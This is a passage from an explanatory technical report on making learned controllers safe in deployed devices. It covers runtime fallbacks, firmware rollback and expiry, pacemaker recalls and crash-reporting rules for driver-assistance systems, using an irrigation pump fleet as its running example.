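Simplex protects only against dangers that someone has specified. A controller that wears out the bearings at 3 bar never leaves the recoverable set, so the pump keeps running it. Each switch also protects only one pump. Other pumps with the same controller version keep running it until they reach the threshold themselves.

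### Fifteen minutes in orbit

The best-documented case of a learned controller with such protection on a small, remote device is InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that two German universities built and that reached orbit in January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a neural network in simulation to turn the satellite to a given direction and hold it there. The network takes in 39 numbers and commands three reaction wheels, small flywheels that turn the satellite by speeding up in the opposite direction. The network's file is about 105 kB. The network runs on a 40 MHz microcontroller with 256 kB of RAM and computes each command in 38 milliseconds, easily fast enough for a control loop that runs once a second.

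At first the team could run tests only while the satellite was over the ground station, for at most 12 minutes at a time. During one pass, on 30 October 2025, an early version of the network turned the satellite to within 1° of its target in 114 seconds. Later the satellite could run stored lists of commands unattended, and the team limited each of these experiments to 15 minutes for safety and to save power.

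The protection is called a Safety Cage. The team took the idea from ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), guidance from the body that sets standards for European space projects. They first listed what a faulty controller could do to the satellite. The main danger was spinning faster than 20° a second, which could strain the flexible antennas, weaken the radio link and reduce the solar power. From this list they derived a few rules:

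| Quantity | Limit in the later experiments |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the satellite | 20° per second about each axis |
| Wheel speed | 1,500 rpm on two axes, 700 rpm on the third |
| Change of wheel speed | 100 rpm per second |
| Length of an experiment | 15 minutes |

The software caps wheel commands at the limits, whatever the network outputs. This also limits how fast the satellite can rotate. Based on Djebko and colleagues' figures for the satellite's mass distribution, a wheel at 1,500 rpm can turn it at only about 12° a second, starting from rest. The satellite turns most easily around the third axis, where 700 rpm is enough for about 24° a second, so the rotation check is still necessary there.

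A separate module, in parallel with the control loop, checks all the measurements against the rules. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the module switches off the active controller and the InnoCube satellite idles, sending no commands to its wheels. The module does not hand over to the classical controller also on board, so this is a fallback to a safe state and not a full Simplex design. Idling is safe because the satellite has solar panels on all its long sides and gains more power than it uses even while tumbling. An operator on the ground has to reset the system before the next experiment.

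In orbit, the wheels behaved in ways the simulator had not modeled. Each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds after it was switched on. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes failed to respond, and its measured speed could jump by more than 150 rpm while its real speed stayed the same. The network reached its target every time, but it took longer to settle than in simulation (44 to 96 seconds in one test, compared with 14 to 38).

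| Test | Network settled within 1° | Classical controller settled within 1° | Margin within which the classical controller always settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same turn seven times | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.8° |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2.0° |

This doesn't show that networks control satellites better than classical methods. InnoCube's engineers had tuned the classical controller for a mission that needed an accuracy of 17° at most, and Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference, not a competitor. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) nevertheless concludes that AI can be reliably applied in safety-critical missions. A handful of 15-minute experiments is weak evidence for that conclusion. Lu, Geng and colleagues reviewed 203 papers in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) and found that most of the evidence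 still comes from simulation.

The Safety Cage remains untested in orbit because the network never broke a rule. Still, the case shows that a few fixed limits and a parallel check fit on a 40 MHz chip and let a team run a learned controller while the satellite is out of contact with the ground. InnoCube can also store several networks, which makes rollback possible.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

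InnoCube could use a simple fallback because doing nothing was safe. A drone that stops its motors at 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later, at more than 100 km/h. Its safe state is on the ground, and the backup controller has to fly it there. At one metre a second, the descent takes 50 seconds, and the battery has to last that long. Whether the drone can recover therefore depends on its charge as well as its height and speed. If the learned controller flies until the battery is nearly empty, the drone is no longer in a recoverable state, even if it is hovering steadily.

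Holding the last command isn't safe either. Ou and colleagues' 56 g drone holds each command until its network sends the next one. If the network hung, the drone might fly steadily into a wall unless its stabilising chip set the speed to zero after a time limit.

A ventilator for a patient who cannot breathe unaided is harder still, because it cannot reach a safe state by itself. A backup controller could deliver breaths at a fixed rate and volume, but those settings would suit the patient only for a while, so the fallback must include an alarm to summon someone. A learned ventilator controller would be hard to justify where nobody can hear the alarm.

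*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, an established system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a preset manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls, then pulls up. The aircraft is still flying when the manoeuvre ends. For a Moon landing, ECSS suggests running a learned and a conventional controller side by side, with a referee function that gives the conventional one more weight as the lander nears the surface.

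### When both controllers use the same broken sensor

When a pressure sensor reads low, the network and the limit check both use the wrong value, and switching to a backup that regulates pressure with the same sensor does not help. If the reading sticks at 2 bar while the target is 3, either controller will keep speeding up the motor. Abdi and colleagues explicitly exclude this case by assuming that faults do not alter sensor readings.

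*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate computing systems can all fail at once if they share a design fault, and that using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor reduces this risk. ECSS gives the example of a spacecraft that uses a learned vision system to judge its distance from another spacecraft as it approaches. A Kalman filter, a conventional way to estimate motion from a series of measurements, computes a range within which the distance should lie. If the vision system's estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can use its other sensors or move away.

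The pump's backup can do without the pressure sensor altogether. The highest pressure that a centrifugal pump can produce grows with the square of its speed. If the pump reaches 10 bar at full speed against a closed valve, then at 70 per cent of full speed it can reach only

10 × 0.7² = 4.9 bar,

whatever the sensor reads. The backup therefore runs the motor at 70 per cent, and stops it if the water level or the motor current suggests that the well is dry. The trigger needs a second source too, such as the monitor's estimate of the expected pressure. ECSS also recommends physical gates, for example an electrical switch that trips when the current is too high. A mechanical pressure switch in the motor's power supply would work even if both controllers and every sensor had failed.

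In *REFLEX*, Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) built a learned controller for moments when a drone's usual estimates of its motion are wrong. They flew a soft-framed drone into a wall at 5 metres per second. The frame survived, but the standard PX4 autopilot usually lost control. PX4 compares each new measurement with a predicted value and rejects the measurement as an error if the difference is large. After the impact, it rejected correct velocity readings for at least a second, and in one test it estimated the speed as near zero while the drone was flying backwards at more than 4 metres per second.

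REFLEX takes over at that point. Its network has 6,916 parameters and runs 100 times a second on the flight controller. Its inputs are acceleration, rate of rotation, the direction of gravity and its own previous command. It gets no position, velocity, heading or height. While the network levels the drone, the software resets the faulty estimates, then checks for a tenth of a second that they agree with new measurements before returning control to the autopilot.

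The drone recovered from 19 of 22 impacts at 5 metres per second, against 1 of 14 with the standard autopilot alone. At 3 metres per second the difference was small, with 9 of 11 recoveries against 10 of 15. Hermeler and colleagues did not test a conventional recovery controller with the same reset, so the reset may account for much of the gain. An outside motion-capture system also triggered the switch and supplied the measurements for the new estimates. A drone in the field would need its own trigger and its own measurements.

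All three failures at the higher speed came after REFLEX had returned control. In one, the autopilot switched to a spare estimator with a similar error and steered the drone back towards the wall. In another, the check tested whether velocity measurements were consistent but did not test height, so it did not detect that the drone was climbing at 2.5 metres per second. Returning from a fallback needs as much care as switching to it, and the monitor should keep running afterwards.

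### Months in fallback

A stopped pump soon gets attention because the farmer sees a dry field and telephones, but a good backup may hide the fault. At 70 per cent speed, the pump still delivers roughly 70 per cent as much water per hour, and the farmer may blame the dry summer for the shortfall. If the pump switches permanently to its backup a month after the technician's visit, the company doesn't find out until the next visit, five months later.

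Pacemakers have no learned controller, but they show how serious an unnoticed fallback can be. Boston Scientific's Accolade family switches to a Safety Mode with limited functions when battery trouble makes the device restart three times within 48 hours, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. The mode is permanent, and in some patients it cannot properly regulate the heartbeat. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) warns that only a clinic visit or remote monitoring can identify it. A patient without monitoring may feel dizzy or faint, or notice nothing until the next appointment.

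By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries related to the problem, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. Even reading data from the device can cause the switch to Safety Mode, because the radio draws power from a weak battery. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures* notes that most of the switches happened during visits when staff were reading out data. The company's software update turns off the wireless link when the battery becomes too weak. This makes a switch less likely, but it also ends remote monitoring for that patient, who appears on a list of unmonitored patients after 14 days.

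An easier option for the pump's makers is to put a flashing lamp on the housing, which costs almost nothing, and a label beside it with the number to call. The pump should also store the time and cause of the switch in memory that later events can't overwrite, so that the technician finds them even if the farmer never looked at the lamp.

The backup can fail unnoticed as well. Suppose the relay that connects it to the motor fails once in 100,000 hours, and only the technician tests it, every 4,380 hours. On average a failure then goes undiscovered for half that interval, so the relay is out of order about

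4,380 / (2 × 100,000) ≈ 2.2 per cent

of the time. In a fleet of 10,000, some 220 pumps have no working backup at any moment. If each pump switches to its backup for a minute every day and checks that the motor responds, a failure lasts half a day on average before the pump detects it, and the number falls to about one.

To get farmers who miss the lamp to call, the company could cut the backup's hours, for example to six a day, but it is better to let the backup run normally for two weeks with the lamp flashing and cut its hours only if nobody has pressed a button to confirm seeing it. Cutting the hours immediately would prompt more calls, but it would leave crops short of water in the hottest weeks, when wells are low and the faulty controller is most likely to have triggered the switch.

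## Patches, rollback, recall and expiry

Switching one pump to its backup leaves the faulty network on that pump and on the rest of the fleet. The company can deal with it in four ways. A patch is a new version that corrects the fault. A rollback returns a device to an earlier version of its software or model. In a recall, the company asks owners to return their devices, have them repaired or stop using them. Expiry is a built-in limit after which the learned controller stops running unless somebody renews it.

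| | Who decides | Delivery route | Version the device needs in storage | How the company confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The company, once it has corrected the fault | Technician, memory stick or radio | None | Somebody reads the version off the device |
| Rollback | The company, or the device by a preset rule | None, if the old version is on the device | A good earlier version | Somebody reads the version off the device |
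| Recall | The company or a regulator | A letter or a call to the owner | None | The owner replies or the device comes back |
| Expiry | The company, before delivery | None to stop, but each renewal needs one | A backup, unless the device can simply stop | Only at the next visit |

When OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, it had the old version and could install and check it on its own servers. A pump company has to provide an earlier version, and a way to install and check it, before the pumps leave the factory.

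### Two slots and a trial boot

An update can leave a device unable to start. If the new firmware crashes before it opens the service port, the technician can't install a repair through that port either. Device makers guard against this with a bootloader, a small program that runs first when the chip gets power and then starts the main firmware. MCUboot is a widely used open-source one. MCUboot's *Bootloader* describes two areas of flash memory, called slots. The primary slot normally holds the version that runs, and the secondary slot holds a candidate. An update then goes as follows:

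1. The running firmware receives the new version from the technician's laptop, writes it into the secondary slot, marks it for a test and restarts the chip.
2. MCUboot computes a hash of the new version and compares it with the hash in the file. It also checks the company's digital signature. If either check fails, it erases the new version and starts the old one.
3. MCUboot swaps the contents of the two slots piece by piece, so that the old version ends up in the secondary slot. It records its progress in flash, and can therefore finish the swap after a power cut.
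4. The new version starts on trial. It runs a self-test and, if the test succeeds, writes a mark that means "OK".
5. At the next restart, MCUboot looks for the mark. If it finds none, it swaps the slots back and starts the old version.

A new version that hangs will not restart by itself, so the last step depends on the watchdog timer to reset the chip.

Keeping a second firmware slot takes memory. If the pump's firmware takes up 150 kB, the second slot takes another 150 kB, and a company that had not planned for it would have to cut the pump's log from 256 kB to 106 kB. Flash wear is not a problem. In MCUboot's example, a 150 kB version that passes through a 4 kB scratch area on flash rated for 10,000 erasures allows about 267 updates, enough for more than a century at two visits a year. MCUboot also has a simpler mode that copies the new version over the old one, but the pump then cannot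 return to the old version.

### A summer fault in a winter trial

The signature proves who released the software and the trial boot proves that it starts, but neither shows that it controls the pump well. The faulty network has a valid signature, reads its sensors and gives the expected command for the stored test input, so it would pass the self-test on every pump.

Even a longer trial can miss rare or seasonal faults. If a fault occurs on average once per 100,000 operating hours, a week on trial has a 0.17 per cent chance of revealing it on any one pump. In January the wells are full, so a version that mishandles low water can run on trial for two months without a surge. A version that mishandles a half-frozen valve would pass a trial in July.

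MCUboot's trial is also unsuited to long periods, because the bootloader reverts an unconfirmed version at the next restart, whatever the cause. If the pump waited two months before writing the "OK" mark, a power cut during that time would undo even a good update.

The company therefore needs a separate probation period in the firmware. The new version writes the "OK" mark after its self-test, and the pump then counts how often that version triggers a fallback. After a set number, for example three in a month, the pump asks MCUboot to swap back to the old version, which is still in the secondary slot. Because the company sets this rule in advance, nobody has to reach the pump. If the surges continue under the old version, the cause is probably a valve or a pipe, and the technician will find the fallback counts for both versions in the log. Probation can last until the next update overwrites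 the old version, so on this pump it could cover a whole irrigation season. It catches only what the pump's limits catch, so it will miss a network that slowly ruins the bearings at normal pressure.

### What the SUIT manifest adds

A pump has to check that an update is meant for its model, which a signature alone doesn't show. The Software Updates for the Internet of Things (SUIT) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is standardising a file that carries this information. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the file as a manifest, a signed bundle of data about the firmware. The manifest identifies the vendor and the class of device, and it contains a digest (a hash) of the firmware, a sequence number that rises with each release, and the installation steps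 as a list of simple commands such as copy, compare, swap and run.

The device must verify the manifest's signature before it executes any of those commands, and it should check that the update is meant for its class of device before it installs anything. The class can be narrower than a product name. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz suggest deriving it from details such as the hardware revision or even the silicon batch in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*. This check is particularly useful for learned controllers. Firmware for the wrong chip usually crashes, and the trial boot catches it, but a network trained for a pump with a small impeller will run on one with a large impeller without an error and control it badly.

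The manifest also makes the delivery route less important. The author's signature protects an update before it is sent, so a compromised repository or courier can block the update but not alter it. Moran and colleagues allow the maker to combine the manifest and firmware in a single file for removable storage, so the company could post memory sticks to farmers. The device can record the result of each command, and a technician can copy this record later as confirmation.

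SUIT is not yet a finished standard. The June 2026 text is draft 37, and IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* lists an earlier draft as blocked in the publication queue. A company can still use the ideas now, since MCUboot already handles checking the signature, swapping in the new image and returning to the previous one.

### Replacing only the network

On many microcontrollers, changing one weight means building new firmware. The company can avoid this by storing the network as data in a separate area of flash, which the firmware reads at startup. PX4's RAPTOR module does this with an SD card. MCUboot can manage several images with two slots each, and a SUIT manifest can describe parts of a device's software as separate components.

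For the pump, an update then shrinks from 150 kB to 3 kB. A technician with a USB cable would hardly notice, but over a slow radio link of 50 bytes a second the update would take one minute instead of 50. Old versions also need little memory. Ten earlier networks take up 30 kB, and the satellite InnoCube likewise stores several. The actual amount depends on the chip, because flash has to be erased in whole sectors. Two network slots take up 8 kB on a chip with 4 kB sectors, but on one with 128 kB sectors they would use all 256 kB of the pump's log memory.

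Separating the network from the firmware brings a new kind of error. If new firmware passes the pressure in kilopascals and the old network takes it in bar, the network gets an input a hundred times too large and computes a valid motor speed from it, and no part of the program reports a problem. MCUboot can check that each image has the versions of the others that it depends on. The company should use this check and test every pair of firmware and network versions that it allows. The network also needs its own signature, because anyone who can replace the weights can control the motor, just as they could by replacing the code.

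A delta update is another way to shrink the file. It contains only the differences from the version already on the device, and the device combines the two to rebuild the new version. This works only with exactly the right starting version, and Moran and colleagues require the manifest to contain an authenticated digest of it. Delta updates suit small corrections to code but save little space for a retrained network, because nearly every weight may have changed and the delta can be as large as the network. On pumps that adapt their own weights, no two devices would have the same starting version, so a single delta could not update the whole fleet. A technician can avoid these problems by installing the complete file from a laptop.

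### Counters that block the last good version

An attacker with access to the service port can reinstall an old firmware version that has a security hole, because the company's signature on it is still genuine. Makers prevent this with an anti-rollback counter. The device stores a number that can only rise and refuses any version with a lower one. The SUIT draft requires every device to reject a manifest whose sequence number is below its current one.

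The counter blocks older versions even when a technician has a good reason to install one. Suppose version 7 is the last good version. Version 8 fixes a vulnerability in the service port's software, so the company raises the counter from 3 to 4, but version 8 also contains the faulty network. When the technician tries to reinstall version 7, the pump rejects it. The company now has to build version 9 from the old network and the new port software, and test the combination, while the pumps keep failing.

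MCUboot partly solves this problem by keeping its hardware counter separate from the version number. The counter need not rise with every release, and the bootloader accepts an older version with the same counter value. The company should raise the counter only to close security holes. It should also wait until a new version has finished its probation before raising the number stored in the pump. Otherwise, the pump can't return to the old version in its secondary slot if the new one fails. In SUIT the number belongs to the manifest, so the company can sign a new manifest with a higher number for the old firmware, but someone still has to bring that manifest to the pump.

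Storing the network separately solves most of the problem, because the port software can then have a strict counter and the network a lenient one. An attacker could still put back an old network, which would make the pump run badly but give no access to its software. If an old network is known to burst pipes, the company can raise the network's counter too.

A counter also doesn't protect an offline device from every outdated release. Moran and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a device that has been out of contact for a long time and offers it firmware newer than its own but older than the latest. If the pump's counter value is 2 and the current release has 5, the pump will accept a vulnerable version with 3 because it has no record of any later release.

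### Six months to deliver a fix

Even with a perfect bootloader, a fix has to travel. In the fleet of 10,000 pumps, the fault that strikes once per 100,000 hours causes 2.4 failures a day. If the company installs the fix at an even pace over D days, a pump waits D/2 days on average, and the fleet has

2.4 × D / 2

further failures after the fix exists. For a network rollout of one week that is about 8. For regular visits over six months it is about 219. The company can do several things to get between those figures:

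| How the company acts | Further failures |
|---|---|
| Network rollout in one week | 8 |
| Technicians visit the 2,000 pumps with low wells first | 44 |
| A letter asks farmers to switch to the backup by hand, and 70 per cent do so within a week | 72 |
| Twice as many technicians, three months | 110 |
| Memory sticks by post, and half the farmers install the fix within two weeks | 118 |
| Regular visits, six months | 219 |

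The second row assumes that only pumps with low wells fail. The company can identify those pumps from the water levels that technicians copied at earlier visits, so it gains more from reordering its visits than from doubling its staff. The letter is a recall in the sense that it takes the controller out of use. It is fast because it needs no technician, but it requires a switch on the housing and an up-to-date list of addresses.

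A rollback also prevents a smaller share of failures when the company relies on visits to deliver updates. Suppose the fault becomes possible on all pumps on the same day, and the company needs 30 days after the tenth known case to write and test a patch. A connected company would have about 90 failures in all, 72 of them during those 30 days, so returning to a stored earlier version would avoid most of the harm. The company that relies on visits would have about 385. A rollback would prevent the same 72, but the rest would result from the time taken to discover the fault and deliver the fix.

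### Half a million pacemakers

The arithmetic holds only if every visit ends with an installed fix. That can be optimistic, as a 2017 update for Abbott's pacemakers shows. The pacemakers, formerly sold under the name St. Jude Medical, had security flaws that an attacker might have used to interfere with them. The FDA approved new firmware in August 2017, but patients could get it only in person from a healthcare provider (Fornell, 2017). According to the American Hospital Association (2017), the update affected 465,000 implanted devices in the United States and took about three minutes to install, and no patient was known to have been harmed through the flaws. Abbott put the update into every pacemaker it made from 28 August, so only older ones required a visit.

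*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25 per cent of patients received the update at their next clinic visit. The other three quarters left with the old firmware, although the equipment to update it was in the same building. If technicians fixed only a quarter of the pumps at each visit, a pump would wait an average of three and a half visit intervals, and the number of further failures would rise from 219 to about 1,500.

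Many of those patients and doctors may have made a sensible choice. The FDA recommended discussing the update at the next regular appointment and weighing its risks against its benefits. In its notice, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reprints, the agency listed how often earlier St. Jude updates had gone wrong. The third column applies those rates to all 465,000 devices:

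| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, and the device reloads the old version | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Patching the pacemaker carried a small chance of stopping it, which is serious for someone whose heart depends on it, and the patch protected against an attack that nobody had yet seen. Deciding whether to patch is easier for a company whose pumps are already bursting pipes, because the harm is already happening.

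At the rate in the first row, about 16 of the 10,000 pumps would have an incomplete update. Clinic visits were slow, but staff were there to notice a failed update, and they had to check afterwards that the pacemaker was not in backup mode and that its settings had not changed. A company that posts memory sticks needs another way to check, such as a lamp that turns green when the new version has passed its self-test and a short code that the farmer can text back.

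Some devices could not take a patch. In April 2018 the FDA approved a similar update for Abbott's defibrillators, which affected some 350,000 patients, according to Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018). On models that could not accept the update, doctors could switch off the radio, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*. This removes the vulnerable part, but the device loses whatever that part did. A pump company can similarly have its technicians permanently disable the learned controller on old pumps and leave them running on the backup.

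Patches can also work well. The Heart Rhythm Society (2024) reported that 17 of 12,000 Abbott AVEIR VR pacemakers had changed mode by themselves, but none with the new firmware had done so. At that rate, however, a maker needs about 2,100 updated devices with the same time in use before the absence of mode changes is good evidence that the fault has gone.

### Expiry instead of withdrawal

None of this helps with a pump that nobody visits. Suppose a farm changes hands, the new owner has no service contract, and the company's letters go to the old address. The pump keeps running with a fault the company knows is dangerous, and has an 8.4 per cent chance of a failure in each year of continuous running. Expiry is the only one of the four measures that can stop the pump, because the company set it before losing contact.

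Existing standards come close to this but don't provide it. Moran and colleagues' information model includes an expiration time for firmware manifests on devices with a trustworthy clock. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) specifies a last date for installing an update, but that date doesn't limit how long the update runs once installed. A pump maker would have to add that limit itself.

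If technicians renew the expiry limit at their visits, the limit has to be longer than six months, so it never stops a faulty version before the technician arrives with a better one. To withdraw a version faster, the company has to involve the farmer. The pump could require a new code every 30 days, which the farmer gets on a phone at home and types in. The pump checks it by computing the same code from its secret key, its software version and a renewal number, so a farmer can't reuse an old one. When the company learns of a fault, it stops issuing codes for that version. The last pump running it stops 30 days later, and the fleet has about 36 further failures instead of 219.

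If a farmer is in hospital during an August drought and nobody enters the code, the motor stops and the crop dies, even though the pump had no fault. If farmers miss 1 per cent of renewals, there will be 100 of these needless stops a month, or 6,000 in five years. If a fault serious enough to need withdrawal occurs once in that time, the codes will prevent 183 failures. Stopping the motor on expiry would therefore be worthwhile only if a failure did more than about 33 times as much harm as a needless stop. That may be true of a machine that can kill someone, but probably not of an irrigation pump in a dry summer.

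If the company goes out of business, all 10,000 pumps will stop within a month. For this case, Moran and colleagues advise that the last valid firmware should have no expiration time. A bankrupt company may never release such a version, so the manufacturer should deposit a permanent renewal code with a third party while it is still operating.

### Expiring into the backup

Most of the harm comes from the pump stopping when its permission runs out, so it is better for the pump to switch from the network to the backup controller, which runs the motor at 70 per cent speed. The farmer in hospital then loses about 30 per cent of the water instead of all of it, and the faulty pump on the farm that changed hands still stops using its network. The pump could also return to the previous network if that one ran for a long time without problems.

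The company can then also choose a longer limit. If the limit is 13 months and each technician's visit renews it automatically, a pump expires only after two missed visits in a row. If technicians miss 5 per cent of visits at random, about 25 pumps in 10,000 will expire, and farmers never have to type a code. Expiry at 13 months does not speed up withdrawal on the pumps that technicians do visit. The letter and the reordered visits work better for those, and expiry is a last resort for pumps that the company has lost track of. Using expiry for more than that would be hard to justify on an irrigation pump.

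Expiry also makes the backup's reliability more important, because an expiry date can switch large numbers of healthy pumps to it, whereas in ordinary use only pumps in trouble switch. A protective mode can itself be dangerous. According to *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025), Boston Scientific said in 2023 that the Safety Mode of its Ingenio pacemakers could pause pacing for about 20 seconds, and that three patients who depended on pacing had died. No maker should let an expiry date alone switch a device like a pacemaker into such a mode.

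### Counting time without a trusted clock

The pump can enforce these limits only if it can measure how much time has passed. Moran and colleagues call a local clock secure if it only moves forward, even across power cuts and firmware updates. A drift of five minutes in six months doesn't matter here, but if a flat battery makes the clock restart at a default date years in the past, the permission never runs out.

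The pump can compare its clock with the newest time in its log and reject any earlier time. But if an electrical disturbance sets the clock to 2099, the pump will expire immediately and reject the correct date for the next seven decades. It should therefore treat a large jump in either direction as a fault, light its lamp, and let the technician set the time with a signed command.

A simpler method counts operating hours instead of using dates. The pump writes a four-byte entry to flash at the start of every hour of operation. A 4 kB sector holds 1,024 entries, so a pump that runs day and night erases the sector eight or nine times a year, far below the 10,000 erases the flash is rated for. Writing the entry at the start of the hour prevents a farmer from stopping the count by cutting the power every 59 minutes. But each start adds an entry, so a pump that starts many times a day will use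 up its allowance early, and the company has to plan for that.

The chance of a failure grows with the hours a pump runs, so a limit of 4,380 running hours caps that chance at about 4.3 per cent, however long those hours take. But a pump that runs only 1,500 hours a year would keep its version for almost three years, and the company may have discovered the fault in the first year. If a pump has a reasonably good clock, its version can have both an hours limit and an expiry date, and expire at whichever comes first.

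Setting the expiry by date also lets the company choose the season. If permission expires on 1 December, a farmer who forgot to renew it has until spring to notice the lamp, and a version that fails at low water is out of use before the wells drop again. A drone should check its permission before take-off and ignore expiry in flight, because switching controllers at a preset moment would add a risk for no benefit.

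## Incident reporting: how the maker learns that something went wrong

A company can patch, roll back or recall a controller only after it learns that something is wrong. If a pump has no connection, the company finds out from the pump's log at the next visit, or earlier if somebody calls.

An event is anything that happens to the device, such as a restart or a rise in pressure. An incident is an event in which the device caused or nearly caused harm, such as a burst pipe or a surge that ended just below the pipe's limit. Notice is the moment when the maker learns that an incident may have happened. A report is a message about an incident, from an owner to the maker or from the maker to an authority. The maker can't report an incident before it has notice.

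### Four steps that multiply

Suppose the controller causes a surge that damages a pipe. Before the company can count this as a case, somebody has to notice the damage, suspect the controller and not just an old pipe, and contact the company. The company then has to be able to confirm what happened. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of getting through all four is their product. With invented values,

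0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015,

so the company ends up with 15 confirmed cases for every 1,000 incidents, although no single step looks hopeless.

At this rate, a pattern takes a long time to appear. Once the fault from the earlier calculations can occur across the fleet, it affects 2.4 pumps a day. The company would then receive one confirmed report every 28 days and ten in about nine months, while the technicians' logs would bring ten cases in 39 days. Reports are more useful when the fault arrives with an update, because the logs then show nothing for six months, while the expected number of confirmed reports reaches one after about 100 days.

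A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because the fleet would need to have 198 incidents before the company had a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one confirmed report.

The result is proportional to each of the four probabilities, so the company can gain most by raising the lowest one. In this example, that means helping farmers to suspect the controller, because that probability could rise fivefold from 0.2, while a probability of 0.5 could only double. The probabilities also depend on the kind of incident. A farmer will telephone within the hour about a flooded road, but will simply order new bearings if the controller slowly ruins the old ones. The company is therefore more likely to hear about sudden, visible damage.

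### What carmakers hear about

Cars provide the best evidence on how makers learn of incidents. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes, and its data usually show how the maker heard of each one. Most of the cars in the data have a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. A maker must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

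NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the maker five days to report a crash after receiving notice of it. Notice means information from any source and in any form, whether or not the maker has verified it, so a newspaper article or a customer's complaint is enough. The five days never start if the maker doesn't hear about the crash. A maker that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

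NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the crash data, warns that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it learns of more. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and the maker may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Even then, the crash may be missing from the data because the owner didn't mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

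The figures fit this warning. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), counts the Level 2 reports up to December 2025. Tesla had submitted 2,439 of them, about 85 per cent of the total. One other maker had submitted 99, another 60, and the remaining 17 no more than 31 each. About 74 per cent of all reports began with telematics, the data a car automatically sends to its maker, and about 12 per cent with complaints or claims. Police, the media, field staff and testing each accounted for less than 3 per cent. Tesla's cars produced 95 per cent of the telematics reports. Among the other makers' reports, roughly a quarter began with telematics.

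These counts can't show whose system is safer, because makers don't have to report how many cars they have sold or how far those cars have driven. Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap. But more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large makers could steer themselves within a lane, and the NTSB concludes that crashes with Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

Telematics alerts the maker quickly, but the information is often incomplete. A car can transmit that its airbag has fired, but not how badly anyone is hurt. In NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), which covers the first 392 crashes, the makers had given the severity of injuries for only 98.

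Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, objects that a duty triggered by notice lets a maker avoid reporting by not collecting the data. It wants the duty to apply to any maker with the technical capability to receive such data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting. It argues that makers have to review every crash they hear of to find the few that qualify for reporting, and that they already submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year under older rules. NHTSA kept both the duty and the definition of notice (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It also declined to require reports of near misses, which would add to the makers' work, so its order covers fewer kinds of event than "incident" does here.

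Consumer Reports has a good case for cars that already send data to the maker. Its proposal would change nothing for an isolated pump, because the maker has no way to receive the pump's data, and might even give the maker a reason not to add a transmitter.

### Two crashes that reached Ford late

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E drove at about 120 km/h into a stationary Honda in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. In the early hours of 3 March, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at about 117 km/h, in a roadworks zone with a limit of 72 km/h, and pushed it into a stationary Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. Both Fords were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before either impact.

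The NTSB attributes the first crash mainly to a driver distracted by the navigation screen and the second to one impaired by alcohol and probably looking at a phone. In both cases it also found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation. Its report is just as informative about how the evidence reached Ford and the investigators. Three modules stored data in each car, and two telematics programmes and an emergency-call system could send data out of it:

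| System | Purpose | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Stores speed, braking and steering | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module | Stores where the driver looked, and one photograph | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| BlueCruise module | Stores detected vehicles, warnings and road images | Nothing | Last 2 seconds |
| Telematic One | Sends driving data, sampled once a second on approved roads | Ended 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
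| Telematic Two | Sends changes in the driver's attention | Ended 6 seconds before | Ended 23 seconds before |
| 911 Assist | Calls the emergency services | No call | Call started after 2 seconds |

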